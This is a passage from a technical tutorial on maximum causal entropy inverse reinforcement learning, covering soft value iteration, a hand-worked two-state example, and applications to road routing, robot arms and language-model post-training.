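Computing $\pi_\theta$ takes one sweep backwards through time. At the last decision, in a given state, the agent chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise $\sum_a\pi(a)\,(Q(a)-\log\pi(a))$. At the maximum, $Q(a)-\log\pi(a)$ has the same value $V$ for every action, since otherwise shifting a little probability between two actions would help. So $\pi(a)=e^{Q(a)-V}$, and because the probabilities sum to 1, $V=\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. The same argument applies one step earlier, with $V$ as the value of what follows:

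$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a|s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)},$$

starting from $V_T=0$. This is soft value iteration, which differs from ordinary value iteration only in replacing the maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp. The soft value exceeds the maximum by at most $\log|A|$, and comes close to it when one action is far better than the rest.

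A state's soft value also rises with the number of good options it leaves open. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated this in 2008 with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The soft value where those two split is $\log 2$ higher than it would be with one route, so the learner takes the shared stretch with probability 2/3 and each complete route with probability 1/3. A model that computes ordinary optimal values and then randomises over them gives the shared stretch probability 1/2 and its two routes 1/4 each. Equal probabilities make sense if the three routes are distinct. If the two that share a stretch differ only in which side of a small square they pass, a driver would probably regard them as one route, and the soft model would give them too much probability in total.

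Economists had already derived the same choice probabilities from a different assumption about the agent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a decision maker who is fully rational but receives a random extra payoff for each action, which an observer cannot see. If these payoffs are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail), the observer sees actions with exactly the probabilities above, and the entropy bonus is the average hidden payoff of the chosen action. An observer therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether an agent makes mistakes or has hidden reasons. Rust's 1988 nested fixed-point algorithm also has the same loop as IRL, with an outer search over reward parameters and a dynamic program solved for each trial value.

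### The forward pass and the cost of both

The forward pass measures how the new policy behaves. It starts from $d_0=\rho$ and pushes probability through the table one step at a time:

$$d_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}d_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a).$$

Here $d_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$. The feature expectations are $\mu(\pi_\theta)=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}d_t(s)\,\pi_t(a|s)\,\phi(s,a)$. One pass to compute $d_t$ is enough for all the features, because only the weighting by $\phi(s,a)$ differs between them.

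Both passes visit every entry of the transition table once per time step, so each takes on the order of $T|S|^2|A|$ operations. Listing all possible trajectories would take exponentially many operations in $T$. On the 128 by 128 grid, skipping the zeros in the table cuts a pass over 100 steps from about 107 billion multiplications to about 26 million.

With an infinite horizon and $\gamma<1$, the learner repeats the backward sweep until the values converge. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in ordinary value iteration. Rawat and Rust describe a soft version of policy iteration that usually needs only a few rounds, but each round requires solving a linear system, which takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations.

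They also describe a method, introduced by Hotz and Miller in 1993, that avoids the repeated planning. It estimates the expert's policy in every state directly from the data, then uses the table to compute, once, the discounted features that follow each action under that policy. With a reward linear in $k$ features, this requires solving $k+1$ linear systems at the start, and the search over $\theta$ then becomes an ordinary fit of choice probabilities. Errors in the estimated policy carry over into the reward, so the method needs plenty of data in the states that matter.

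### Two states and two decisions

A problem with two states, L and R, is small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in L and makes two decisions. "Stay" always leaves it where it is, and "move" switches state with probability 0.8 and otherwise has no effect. The agent receives a reward of $\theta$ for each step that ends in R, including a step that began there, without discounting. The only feature is the number of steps that end in R, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and the expert's average is 1.2.

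The reward depends on where the step ends, so the planner uses each action's expected reward. From L, staying earns 0 and moving earns $0.8\theta$. From R, staying earns $\theta$ and moving earns $0.2\theta$, since a failed move leaves the agent in R.

At $\theta=0$ all actions are equally good, so the policy chooses between them with equal probability. The first step ends in R with probability $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The second step ends in R with probability 0.4 from L and $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2=0.6$ from R, which gives $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=0.48$ overall. The learner therefore averages $0.4+0.48=0.88$ arrivals. The gradient is $1.2-0.88=+0.32$, so the weight on arrivals should rise.

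At $\theta=1$ the backward pass begins with the second decision. In L the Q-values are 0 for staying and 0.8 for moving. The soft value is $\log(e^0+e^{0.8})=1.171$, and the probability of moving is $e^{0.8-1.171}=0.690$. In R the Q-values are 1 for staying and 0.2 for moving, so the soft value is 1.371 and the probability of staying is also 0.690. At the first decision, staying in L is worth 1.171, the value of facing the second decision from there. Moving is worth

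$$0.8+0.8\times1.371+0.2\times1.171=2.131,$$

and the agent moves with probability $e^{2.131}/(e^{1.171}+e^{2.131})=0.723$.

The forward pass then gives a probability of $0.723\times0.8=0.578$ that the first step ends in R. The second step ends in R with probability $0.690\times0.8=0.552$ from L and $0.690+0.310\times0.2=0.752$ from R. The overall probability that the second step ends in R is therefore $0.422\times0.552+0.578\times0.752=0.668$. The learner now averages 1.246 arrivals, slightly more than the expert, so the gradient is $-0.046$. The right weight lies between 0 and 1, much nearer to 1.

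| | θ = 0 | θ = 0.86 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second decision** | | | |
| Q, stay in L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, move from L | 0 | 0.688 | 0.800 |
| Soft value of L | 0.693 | 1.095 | 1.171 |
| Q, stay in R | 0 | 0.860 | 1.000 |
| Q, move from R | 0 | 0.172 | 0.200 |
| Soft value of R | 0.693 | 1.267 | 1.371 |
| Probability of moving from L | 0.500 | 0.666 | 0.690 |
| Probability of staying in R | 0.500 | 0.666 | 0.690 |
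| **First decision, in L** | | | |
| Q, stay | 0.693 | 1.095 | 1.171 |
| Q, move | 0.693 | 1.921 | 2.131 |
| Soft value | 1.386 | 2.284 | 2.455 |
| Probability of moving | 0.500 | 0.695 | 0.723 |
| **Forward pass** | | | |
| First step ends in R | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.578 |
| First step ends in L | 0.600 | 0.444 | 0.422 |
| Second step ends in R, from L | 0.400 | 0.532 | 0.552 |
| Second step ends in R, from R | 0.600 | 0.732 | 0.752 |
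| Second step ends in R, overall | 0.480 | 0.644 | 0.668 |
| Expected arrivals | 0.880 | 1.200 | 1.246 |
| Gradient, 1.2 minus arrivals | +0.320 | 0.000 | −0.046 |

The numbers follow a formula. At the second decision the better action leads the worse one by $0.8\theta$ in either state, and R is worth $0.2\theta$ more than L. A first move therefore gains $0.8\theta$ at once and $0.8\times0.2\theta$ later, a lead of $0.96\theta$. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the expected number of arrivals is

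$$\mu(\theta)=0.96\,\sigma(0.96\,\theta)+0.8\,\sigma(0.8\,\theta).$$

Setting this equal to 1.2 gives $\theta=0.8599$. Gradient steps with $\alpha=2$ take $\theta$ from 0 to 0.640, 0.794, 0.839 and 0.853, each closing about two thirds of the remaining gap. At $\theta=0.86$, the upper limit $g(\theta)=2.284-1.2\times0.86$ is 1.252. The policy's causal entropy is also 1.252, so the two sides of the duality argument agree. Choosing evenly throughout would give an entropy of 1.386.

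The iteration converges for any fixed step size $\alpha$ below $2/0.39\approx5.1$, because the slope of $\mu(\theta)$ is steepest at $\theta=0$, where it is 0.39. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a harder setting, in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of a very large population. There too, with linear rewards, a bound on the curvature of the dual justifies a constant step size.

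### What the size of θ means

Doubling every reward doesn't change a perfectly optimal expert's behavior, but it makes an expert in the soft model more consistent. The agent would move first with probability 0.87 at $\theta=2$, compared with 0.72 at $\theta=1$. We can infer only the ratio of the reward to the temperature (the amount of randomness) from the data, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows convention and fixes the temperature at 1. The weight of 0.86 is relative to that temperature, so it could describe an expert who mildly likes R, or one who likes R very much but makes many mistakes.

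Gleave and Toyer prove that potential shaping leaves the soft policy unchanged too. The example has a unique answer because its reward has only one free parameter.

No finite weight matches an optimal expert. Such an expert moves out of L and stays in R, averaging $0.8+0.96=1.76$ arrivals, and the soft policy approaches 1.76 only as $\theta$ goes to infinity. With few demonstrations, a lucky run of successful moves could even push the recorded average above 1.76, which is higher than any policy's expected count. In their 2010 theorem, Ziebart and colleagues assume that the required feature expectations are achievable and that every action has positive probability, and they suggest matching only to within a small tolerance when this fails.

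Ordinary sampling error is a more common problem. At the matching policy, the number of arrivals has a standard deviation of 0.76 per run, so an average over 100 recorded runs has a standard error of 0.076. The slope of $\mu(\theta)$ there is 0.34, so the resulting error in $\theta$ is about 0.22. A single run can even give feature matching a gradient with the wrong sign. If an expert tries to move twice and fails both times, the run records no arrivals, and feature matching from $\theta=0$ produces a gradient of $-0.88$. The gradient of the log-likelihood of the expert's two actions is $+0.88$, because both were attempts to reach R. The two methods agree only when the effects of chance average out over many runs.

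Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning needs no special changes to handle imperfect experts. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues generated five 100-step flights of a simulated helicopter by adding noise to a controller that was optimal for hovering. They compared the method with maximum margin planning, which looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations have a lower cost than all alternatives. Maximum margin planning produced a poor controller because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller that was optimal for the maximum causal entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. The helicopter's states are continuous, but the backward pass has a closed-form solution because the simulator had linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and the cost was quadratic.

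### Why trajectory entropy fails when transitions are random

The entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. When outcomes are certain, the transition entropy is zero, so maximising trajectory entropy is the same as maximising causal entropy. When outcomes are random, maximising trajectory entropy also favours actions with less predictable outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this added incentive "bonus entropy". In the two-state problem, "move" has an outcome entropy of 0.50 and "stay" has none, so at the last decision an agent that maximises trajectory entropy and has no reward would move with probability $\sigma(0.50)=0.62$. An observer using trajectory entropy would expect this imbalance from an indifferent expert, and would mistake evenly random behaviour for a preference.

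The 2008 paper handled random transitions with an approximation that has a related flaw. It gives each path a probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$ times the transition probabilities along it. An agent may be unable to produce the resulting distribution, because the reward raises the probability of lucky outcomes as well as good choices. At $\theta=1$ in the two-state problem, the approximation implies that a first move succeeds with probability 0.93, but the true probability is 0.8 under any policy. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) states more generally that the distribution with the highest path entropy may not factor into a policy and the given transition probabilities.

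The two algorithms differ in one line of the backward pass. The 2010 version averages the soft values of the possible next states, $\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$. The 2008 version averages their exponentials and then takes the logarithm, $\log\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$. This result is never smaller than the 2010 average, and it gives more weight to next states with higher values.

Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, where this matters a great deal. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route of two steps, or try a shortcut that reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise gives a reward of $-100$. The shortcut is worth $-49.5$ on average. In the average of exponentials, the bad outcome contributes almost nothing and the shortcut's value is $1-\log2=0.31$, so the 2008 model ranks it above the safe route whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.31. With a goal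 worth 10, the threshold rises to 0.93. An IRL method with this planner would predict that any expert who wanted to reach the goal would take the shortcut, and would infer the wrong reward from one who sensibly took the safe route.

Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged the approximation, which they justified by assuming that randomness in the transitions has little effect on behaviour. They applied their method to taxi routes on a road network, where the problem does not arise because the model treats every turn as certain to lead to the next road.

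### A neural network as the reward

A weighted sum of features is a strong restriction on the reward, but the gradient doesn't depend on it. For any differentiable reward $r_\theta(s)$ on states, the chain rule splits the likelihood gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\sum_s\big(D_E(s)-D_\theta(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s),$$

where $D_E(s)$ and $D_\theta(s)$ are the total expected visits of the expert and the learner to state $s$. The backward and forward passes supply the first factor. If the reward is a neural network, backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each weight of a network affects its output, supplies the second. For a linear reward $\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s)$ is just $\phi(s)$, and the formula reduces to the difference in feature expectations. In the two-state problem, the expert's two steps end in R 1.2 times and in L 0.8 times on average,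 while the learner at $\theta=0$ has 0.88 and 1.12. The network would receive an error signal of $+0.32$ on its output for R and $-0.32$ on its output for L.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks in this way on artificial grids. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy with 30% random actions mixed in. In one test, Binaryworld, each cell was randomly coloured red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four cells in the 3 by 3 block centred on it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can represent this pattern, but the network learned it. It did much better than both the linear method and a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar rewards. On Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid whose rewards vary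 more smoothly, the Gaussian process did well with fewer demonstrations, and the network caught up as more were added.

Representing the reward with a neural network changes only the reward update. Wulfmeier and colleagues still use the transition table to solve the full decision problem before each weight update. But the search over network weights is no longer convex, and Gleave and Toyer point out that the maximum-entropy argument no longer applies to a non-linear reward, though the method seems to work well in practice.

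More flexibility also makes it easier to fit the behaviour without finding the expert's motives. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case for rewards that may depend on both state and action. The reward $r(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, always reproduces the expert exactly, because every soft value is zero and the soft policy is $\pi_E$. Since this reward only copies the policy, the soft policy stays the same if the transition probabilities change, whereas an expert with real goals would adapt.

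## Known dynamics that are too large to tabulate

Soft value iteration needs the probability of each next state and a list of states to sweep over. A transition table supplies both, but in many practical problems only one is available. The dynamics are known if the learner can compute $P(s'|s,a)$ for any given state and action. The states are listable if a computer can store a value for each one and visit them all in a reasonable time.

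| | Listable states | Too many states to list |
|---|---|---|
| **Known dynamics** | Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid | A language model writing text |
| **Unknown dynamics** | A machine with five stages of wear and unmeasured failure rates | A robot hand folding a towel |

An operator who doesn't know the machine's failure rates can estimate them by watching it in each of its five stages, and then plan with the estimates. In text generation, the learner can compute any single transition exactly, but it could never complete a sweep over all the states because there are too many.

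In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) similarly classify common reinforcement learning tasks. They class the dynamics of board games, with around $10^{100}$ positions, as known and those of Atari video games as unknown. An Atari game is a program with fixed rules, but its dynamics are "unknown" in the sense that the usual algorithms can't access those rules and only send button presses and receive screen images.

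### How a grid grows

The obvious way to list continuous states is to divide each dimension into bins. The table below is for a robot arm whose state is the angle and speed of each joint, with 20 bins per dimension and five possible torques per joint. It assumes that each action leads to a single cell and that a computer makes a billion updates per second.

| | 1 joint | 3 joints | 6 joints |
|---|---|---|---|
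| State dimensions | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Cells | 400 | 64 million | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Actions | 5 | 125 | 15,625 |
| Updates in one sweep of value iteration | 2,000 | 8 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time for one sweep | 2 microseconds | 8 seconds | about 2,000 years |

Storing one eight-byte number per cell for the six-joint arm would take 33 petabytes. For the three-joint arm, the problem is the running time of the IRL loop. A hundred sweeps for each of a hundred candidate rewards take 22 hours, even on a coarse grid with 18-degree angle bins. Halving the bin width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 64 and increases the running time to 59 days.

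In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) ran maximum entropy IRL on a grid for a simulated arm. It became intractable when the arm had more than two joints (four dimensions). Faster computers raise this limit only slightly, because each additional joint multiplies the number of grid cells by 400.

### Road networks: a very large but sparse table

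A road network has far more states than any grid in the earlier experiments, but each state leads to only a few others. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) worked with a road graph of about 200 million states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn onto another segment, and every turn succeeds. A table with a row and a column for every segment would have $4\times10^{16}$ entries, but a segment typically has fewer than ten exits, so a list of exits needs fewer than 2 billion entries.

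No simulator is needed, because the map shows where every turn leads. The difficulty is the amount of planning, because each destination defines a slightly different decision problem with its own values, and Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million recorded trips. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each one in parallel, using 1.4 years of graphics-processor time in total.

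They also compressed the graph. The program stores exits in a rectangular array, which gives every segment as many slots as the one with the most exits. Splitting a node with many exits into several nodes with fewer makes the array narrower without losing any routes. Merging a segment that has a single exit into the segment after it removes a state where the driver has no choice to make. The merged segment's features are the sums of the originals, so merging is exact for a linear reward and approximate for a neural network. In a test region, splitting and merging together reduced 124,402 nodes to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy.

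The planner is the other place to save time. Ordinary soft value iteration on a road network begins with information only at the destination, and each sweep carries that information one segment further. Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), the method that Barnes and colleagues introduce, starts from a much better guess:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, computes the reward of the best route to the destination from every segment.
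2. Starting from those values, the planner runs $H$ rounds of soft value iteration.
3. The forward pass follows the resulting random policy for $H$ steps from points on the demonstrated route, and then follows the single best route to the destination.

With an infinite horizon $H$, the method is maximum entropy IRL. With $H=1$ it is Bayesian IRL, which assumes that drivers choose each turn with some randomness but judge it by the best route that follows. With $H=0$ it is maximum margin planning, which has no randomness. A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

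A finite horizon also avoids a numerical problem. Suppose every segment offers two onward turns, each with reward $r$. There are $2^n$ routes of $n$ segments, and each has weight $e^{rn}$ under the maximum entropy model, so their total weight is $(2e^r)^n$. If $r$ is above about $-0.69$, this total grows with $n$, and the sum over routes of all lengths is infinite. Barnes and colleagues prove the general version of this condition. In their experiments, large spikes in the training loss tended to appear when rewards came close to zero.

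Route quality here is the share of trips in which the recommended route matched the driver's exactly. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, routes recommended using the learned reward matched on 49.6% of driving trips and baseline routes on 42.8%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the figures were 55.6% and 44.8%, a relative gain of about 24%, but these come from nine test cities because worldwide data were unavailable.

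The new planner contributed little to these gains. In the nine cities, with the same reward model, RHIP matched 50.3% of driving routes, maximum entropy IRL 50.1% and Bayesian IRL 49.9%. Barnes and colleagues call RHIP's lead over the next best method statistically significant, but the p-values, 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, are both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some randomness helps, since a version of maximum margin planning reached only 46.8%. The reward model made the largest difference. RHIP matched 45.5% with a linear reward, and adding a neural network and a separate parameter for every road segment raised this to 50.3%.

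Some of those parameters correct the map instead of describing drivers' preferences. In Spokane, the map wrongly marked a segment with flexible posts across it as drivable, and the model learned a large negative reward there. In Nottingham, it learned a large positive reward for a segment that the map wrongly listed as private. Errors in the map become errors in the known dynamics, and a flexible reward can compensate for them. Anyone who later corrected the map would have to learn those rewards again.

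Inferring a reward is also more practical than copying drivers directly, because it needs only one number per turn, while a policy needs one for every combination of turn and destination. A fast graph search can then answer each route request using rewards stored in a database.

### Smooth dynamics: derivatives around the demonstration

From any position, a robot arm has too many possible next states to list, but its motion is smooth, so a slightly larger torque moves it slightly further. Levine and Koltun's continuous inverse optimal control (CIOC) uses this smoothness to learn a reward without planning.

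They assume deterministic dynamics $x_t=F(x_{t-1},u_t)$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the action, and a fixed number of steps. In the maximum entropy model, the probability density of a whole action sequence $u$ is

$$p(u|x_0)=\frac{e^{r(u)}}{\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u},$$

where $r(u)$ is the total reward along the trajectory that $u$ produces. The numerator requires only the demonstration. The denominator covers every action sequence the expert could have chosen, and computing it exactly takes a soft backward pass over the whole state space.

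CIOC replaces $r(\tilde u)$ in the denominator with a quadratic approximation around the demonstrated actions. The exponential of a downward-curving quadratic is a Gaussian bell, and its integral has a formula. Let $g$ be the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions, $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives (no longer a horizon), and $d$ the number of action values in the sequence. As Levine and Koltun show, the log-likelihood is then approximately

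$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log2\pi.$$

At a peak the reward curves downwards in every direction, so the first term is negative unless $g$ is zero. It penalises rewards under which the expert could have done better with a small adjustment. The second term favours rewards with a sharp peak, under which small deviations would have done much worse.

For example, suppose an expert chooses a single number $u$, the target is $c$, and the reward is $-\frac12k(u-c)^2$ with an unknown weight $k$. Then $g=-k(u-c)$ and $H=-k$, so

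$$\mathcal L=-\tfrac12k(u-c)^2+\tfrac12\log k-\tfrac12\log2\pi.$$

If the expert typically misses the target by 0.1, the likelihood is highest at a weight of $k=1/0.1^2=100$, and if the typical miss is 0.2, it is highest at $k=25$. The approximation is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

In a longer task, the reward usually depends on states while the expert chooses actions, so the learner needs to know how each action changes later states. Let $B_t$ be the derivative of $F$ with respect to the action at time $t$, and $A_t$ its derivative with respect to the previous state. A small change in $u_t$ changes $x_t$ by $B_t$ times that amount, $x_{t+1}$ by $A_{t+1}B_t$ times and $x_{t+2}$ by $A_{t+2}A_{t+1}B_t$ times. The chain rule combines these products with the derivatives of the reward to give $g$ and $H$. The fast version of CIOC ignores the second derivatives of $F$, which makes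 its computation time proportional to the length of the demonstration. Levine and Koltun found that the slower version, which keeps them, gave similar results.

These derivatives take the place of a simulator. A learner with the equations of motion can compute them by differentiation, while one with query access to a deterministic simulator can estimate them by slightly changing each state dimension and torque in turn and observing how the next state changes. For the six-joint arm, with 12 state dimensions and 6 torques, this takes about 18 extra queries per step of the demonstration, whereas the grid has $4\times10^{15}$ cells. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) later introduced a sample-based alternative.

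Because CIOC examines only small changes, it can learn from an expert who is only locally optimal. For example, a driver may take every corner perfectly on an unnecessarily long route. A method that assumes global optimality would look for a reward that makes the long route best, but CIOC works as long as the driver takes the corners well. Levine and Koltun tested this on a simulated two-dimensional plane with one attractive peak and four pits. With locally optimal examples, CIOC converged to the correct policy, but grid-based maximum entropy IRL did not, however many examples it had.

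Because of this tolerance, CIOC learns less than it could from a globally optimal expert. The denominator of its likelihood counts only alternatives near the demonstration, so a much higher reward peak somewhere else doesn't lower the likelihood. The method also needs reward features without sudden jumps, and Levine and Koltun left random dynamics to future work.

They also tested CIOC on human driving. People controlled the accelerator, brakes and steering of a continuously moving car, whereas Abbeel and Ng's highway driver only steered, at a fixed speed. CIOC learned each driving style from sixteen 13-second examples. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, and the human averaged 158.2. The learned tailgater matched the human less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3, and spending 111 seconds close behind other cars compared with 99.5.

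CIOC learns the reward without a planner, but producing behaviour from that reward still requires planning. To score the rewards on the arm and the plane, Levine and Koltun solved a discretised version of the task with value iteration and refined the resulting paths.

### Text generation: an exact simulator at no cost

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as an MDP without a reward, in which the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that these transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness is in the policy. However, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one prompt has $10^{50}$ possible ten-token continuations, which is too many to tabulate.

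Planning works on road networks because many routes pass through the same junction, so one stored value serves them all. In text generation, two different texts never become the same text by growing longer, so the states form a tree, and sweeping it means listing every possible response.

The learner can sample instead of tabulating the dynamics. Appending a token simulates the environment exactly and takes almost no compute, although running the language model that chooses the token takes much more. The learner can also start from any partial answer and return to it any number of times, so it has both query access and reset access.

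Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, show how samples enter the IRL loop. They train a policy to earn reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for a reward $r_\theta$ on a question $x$ and answer $y$ has a formula,

$$\pi_\theta(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, so the learner cannot compute it. It can approximate the policy by reinforcement learning on sampled answers, and then estimate the gradient for the reward,

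$$\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big),$$

by averaging over expert answers and its own. For a linear reward this is the familiar difference in feature expectations. On a puzzle that asks for 24 from four given integers, their method nearly matched reinforcement learning with an exact answer checker.

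The features can be as simple as Abbeel and Ng's. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes each response with eight numbers, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A small classifier learns to use these numbers to separate demonstrations from the model's own samples, and its output becomes the reward. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrations token by token, beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons that an AI judge could decide. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8%. Training on the reward without the fine-tuning reached only 72.1%, so sampling worked best here when added to imitation.

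Fine-tuning needs no samples from the model, and in this setting it is already a form of IRL. In soft value iteration without discounting, $\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. When the next state $s'$ is certain, $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$. Over a whole response the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0).$$

The log-probability of a response is its total reward minus a constant for the prompt. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the same cancellation to connect fine-tuning with an IRL objective. The reward that comes with a fine-tuned model is therefore a copy of the policy, which is Rawat and Rust's extreme case. Sampling is useful when the reward is more restricted, for instance when it scores only the final answer and not the reasoning.

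Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, tested a reward of this kind. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability that an answer came from the reference set, and this estimate is the only reward. On four-digit multiplication, the trained model got 94.9% of held-out problems right. Fine-tuning on the same reference answers got 0.5%, and reinforcement learning with an exact checker got 93.8% after shorter training. On a task that converts written molecular structures into chemical formulas, fine-tuning did better, with 94.5% against 81.6%. The references contain no reasoning, so the comparisons with fine-tuning reflect the benefits of both reasoning and sampling. Bou and colleagues suggest that the chemistry task may depend less on explicit reasoning.

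The quality of the reward became the main limit on performance in these experiments, since knowing the transitions exactly does not help a weak judge recognise a good answer. On a programming puzzle, the success rate was 71.8% with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters and 87.8% with one of 32 billion.

Good responses can be hard to find even when a simulator is readily available. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that earlier theoretical methods for learning chains of reasoning from a reward require an intractable search over complete responses. Their algorithm instead chooses one token at a time, using estimates of each partial text's value. It also queries the expert about what to write next in texts that the learner began, and a fixed set of demonstrations cannot provide those answers.

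The simulator is exact only while the language model generates all the text. When the model runs a web search or waits for a user's reply, the next piece of text comes from outside the model, so the learner no longer knows the transition probabilities. It has to get samples from the search engine, the user, or a program that imitates them.

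## Replacing the planner with rollouts

Soft value iteration and the forward pass both need transition probabilities, which nobody has for a robot arm pouring almonds. The reward update needs less. For any differentiable reward $r_\theta$, the gradient of the expert's log-likelihood is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

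The subtracted part is the learner's term. If $G_\theta(\tau)$ stands for the discounted sum of reward gradients along a trajectory, this term is

$$\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,G_\theta(\tau),$$

where the trajectory probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ includes the unknown transition probabilities. The sum is an expectation, so the average of $G_\theta$ over $N$ rollouts of $\pi_\theta$ estimates it without bias. The environment draws each next state with the right probability, and the learner never has to know what that probability was. Episodic access is therefore enough.

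### A hundred rollouts in the two-state problem

In the example with states L and R, the expert averages 1.2 arrivals in R and the exact answer is $\theta=0.86$. Suppose the learner still computes $\pi_\theta$ with the backward pass but estimates the expected number of arrivals by running the policy. Near the solution, the number of arrivals varies as much between the learner's runs as between the expert's, so 100 rollouts bring the same error as 100 recorded runs, which is 0.076 in the count, or about 0.22 in $\theta$.

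| Rollouts per estimate | Standard error of the count | Equivalent error in θ | Chance of a gradient with the wrong sign at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.22 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.07 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.0076 | 0.02 | negligible |

A few rollouts are enough to find the gradient's sign when $\theta$ is far from the solution. At $\theta=0$ the true gradient is $+0.32$, and even 10 rollouts give the right sign about nine times in ten. At $\theta=1$ the true gradient is only $-0.046$, and 100 rollouts give the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. It therefore makes sense to start with small batches and enlarge them as the gradient shrinks.

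With exact gradients and a step size of $\alpha=2$, the learner came within 0.01 of the answer in four steps. With 100 fresh rollouts per step, its first step reaches $0.64\pm0.15$, and later steps fluctuate around 0.86 with a standard deviation of about 0.16, however long the loop runs. Reducing the step size to 0.2 cuts the standard deviation to about 0.04, because each estimate now moves $\theta$ only slightly and the errors of many rounds average out. However, the learner then takes about ten rounds to halve the remaining distance.

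The number of demonstrations limits how many rollouts are useful. If the figure of 1.2 comes from 100 recorded runs, it already introduces an error of 0.22 in $\theta$. Using 1,000 rollouts on the learner's side makes the combined error only 5% larger, so using a million would barely reduce it.

These rollouts replaced the forward pass, but the backward pass still supplied $\pi_\theta$. Without transition probabilities, the learner would have to find that policy by reinforcement learning after every change to the reward, which Gleave and Toyer say takes an extremely large amount of computation. The learner can avoid this by sampling from some other policy and correcting for the difference, or by keeping a single policy, running it, and improving it a little in each round.

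### Reweighting trajectories from another policy

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution $p$ from samples of another distribution $q$. It gives each sample a weight $w$ proportional to $p/q$, so that

$$\mathbb E_p[f]=\frac{\mathbb E_q[w f]}{\mathbb E_q[w]}.$$

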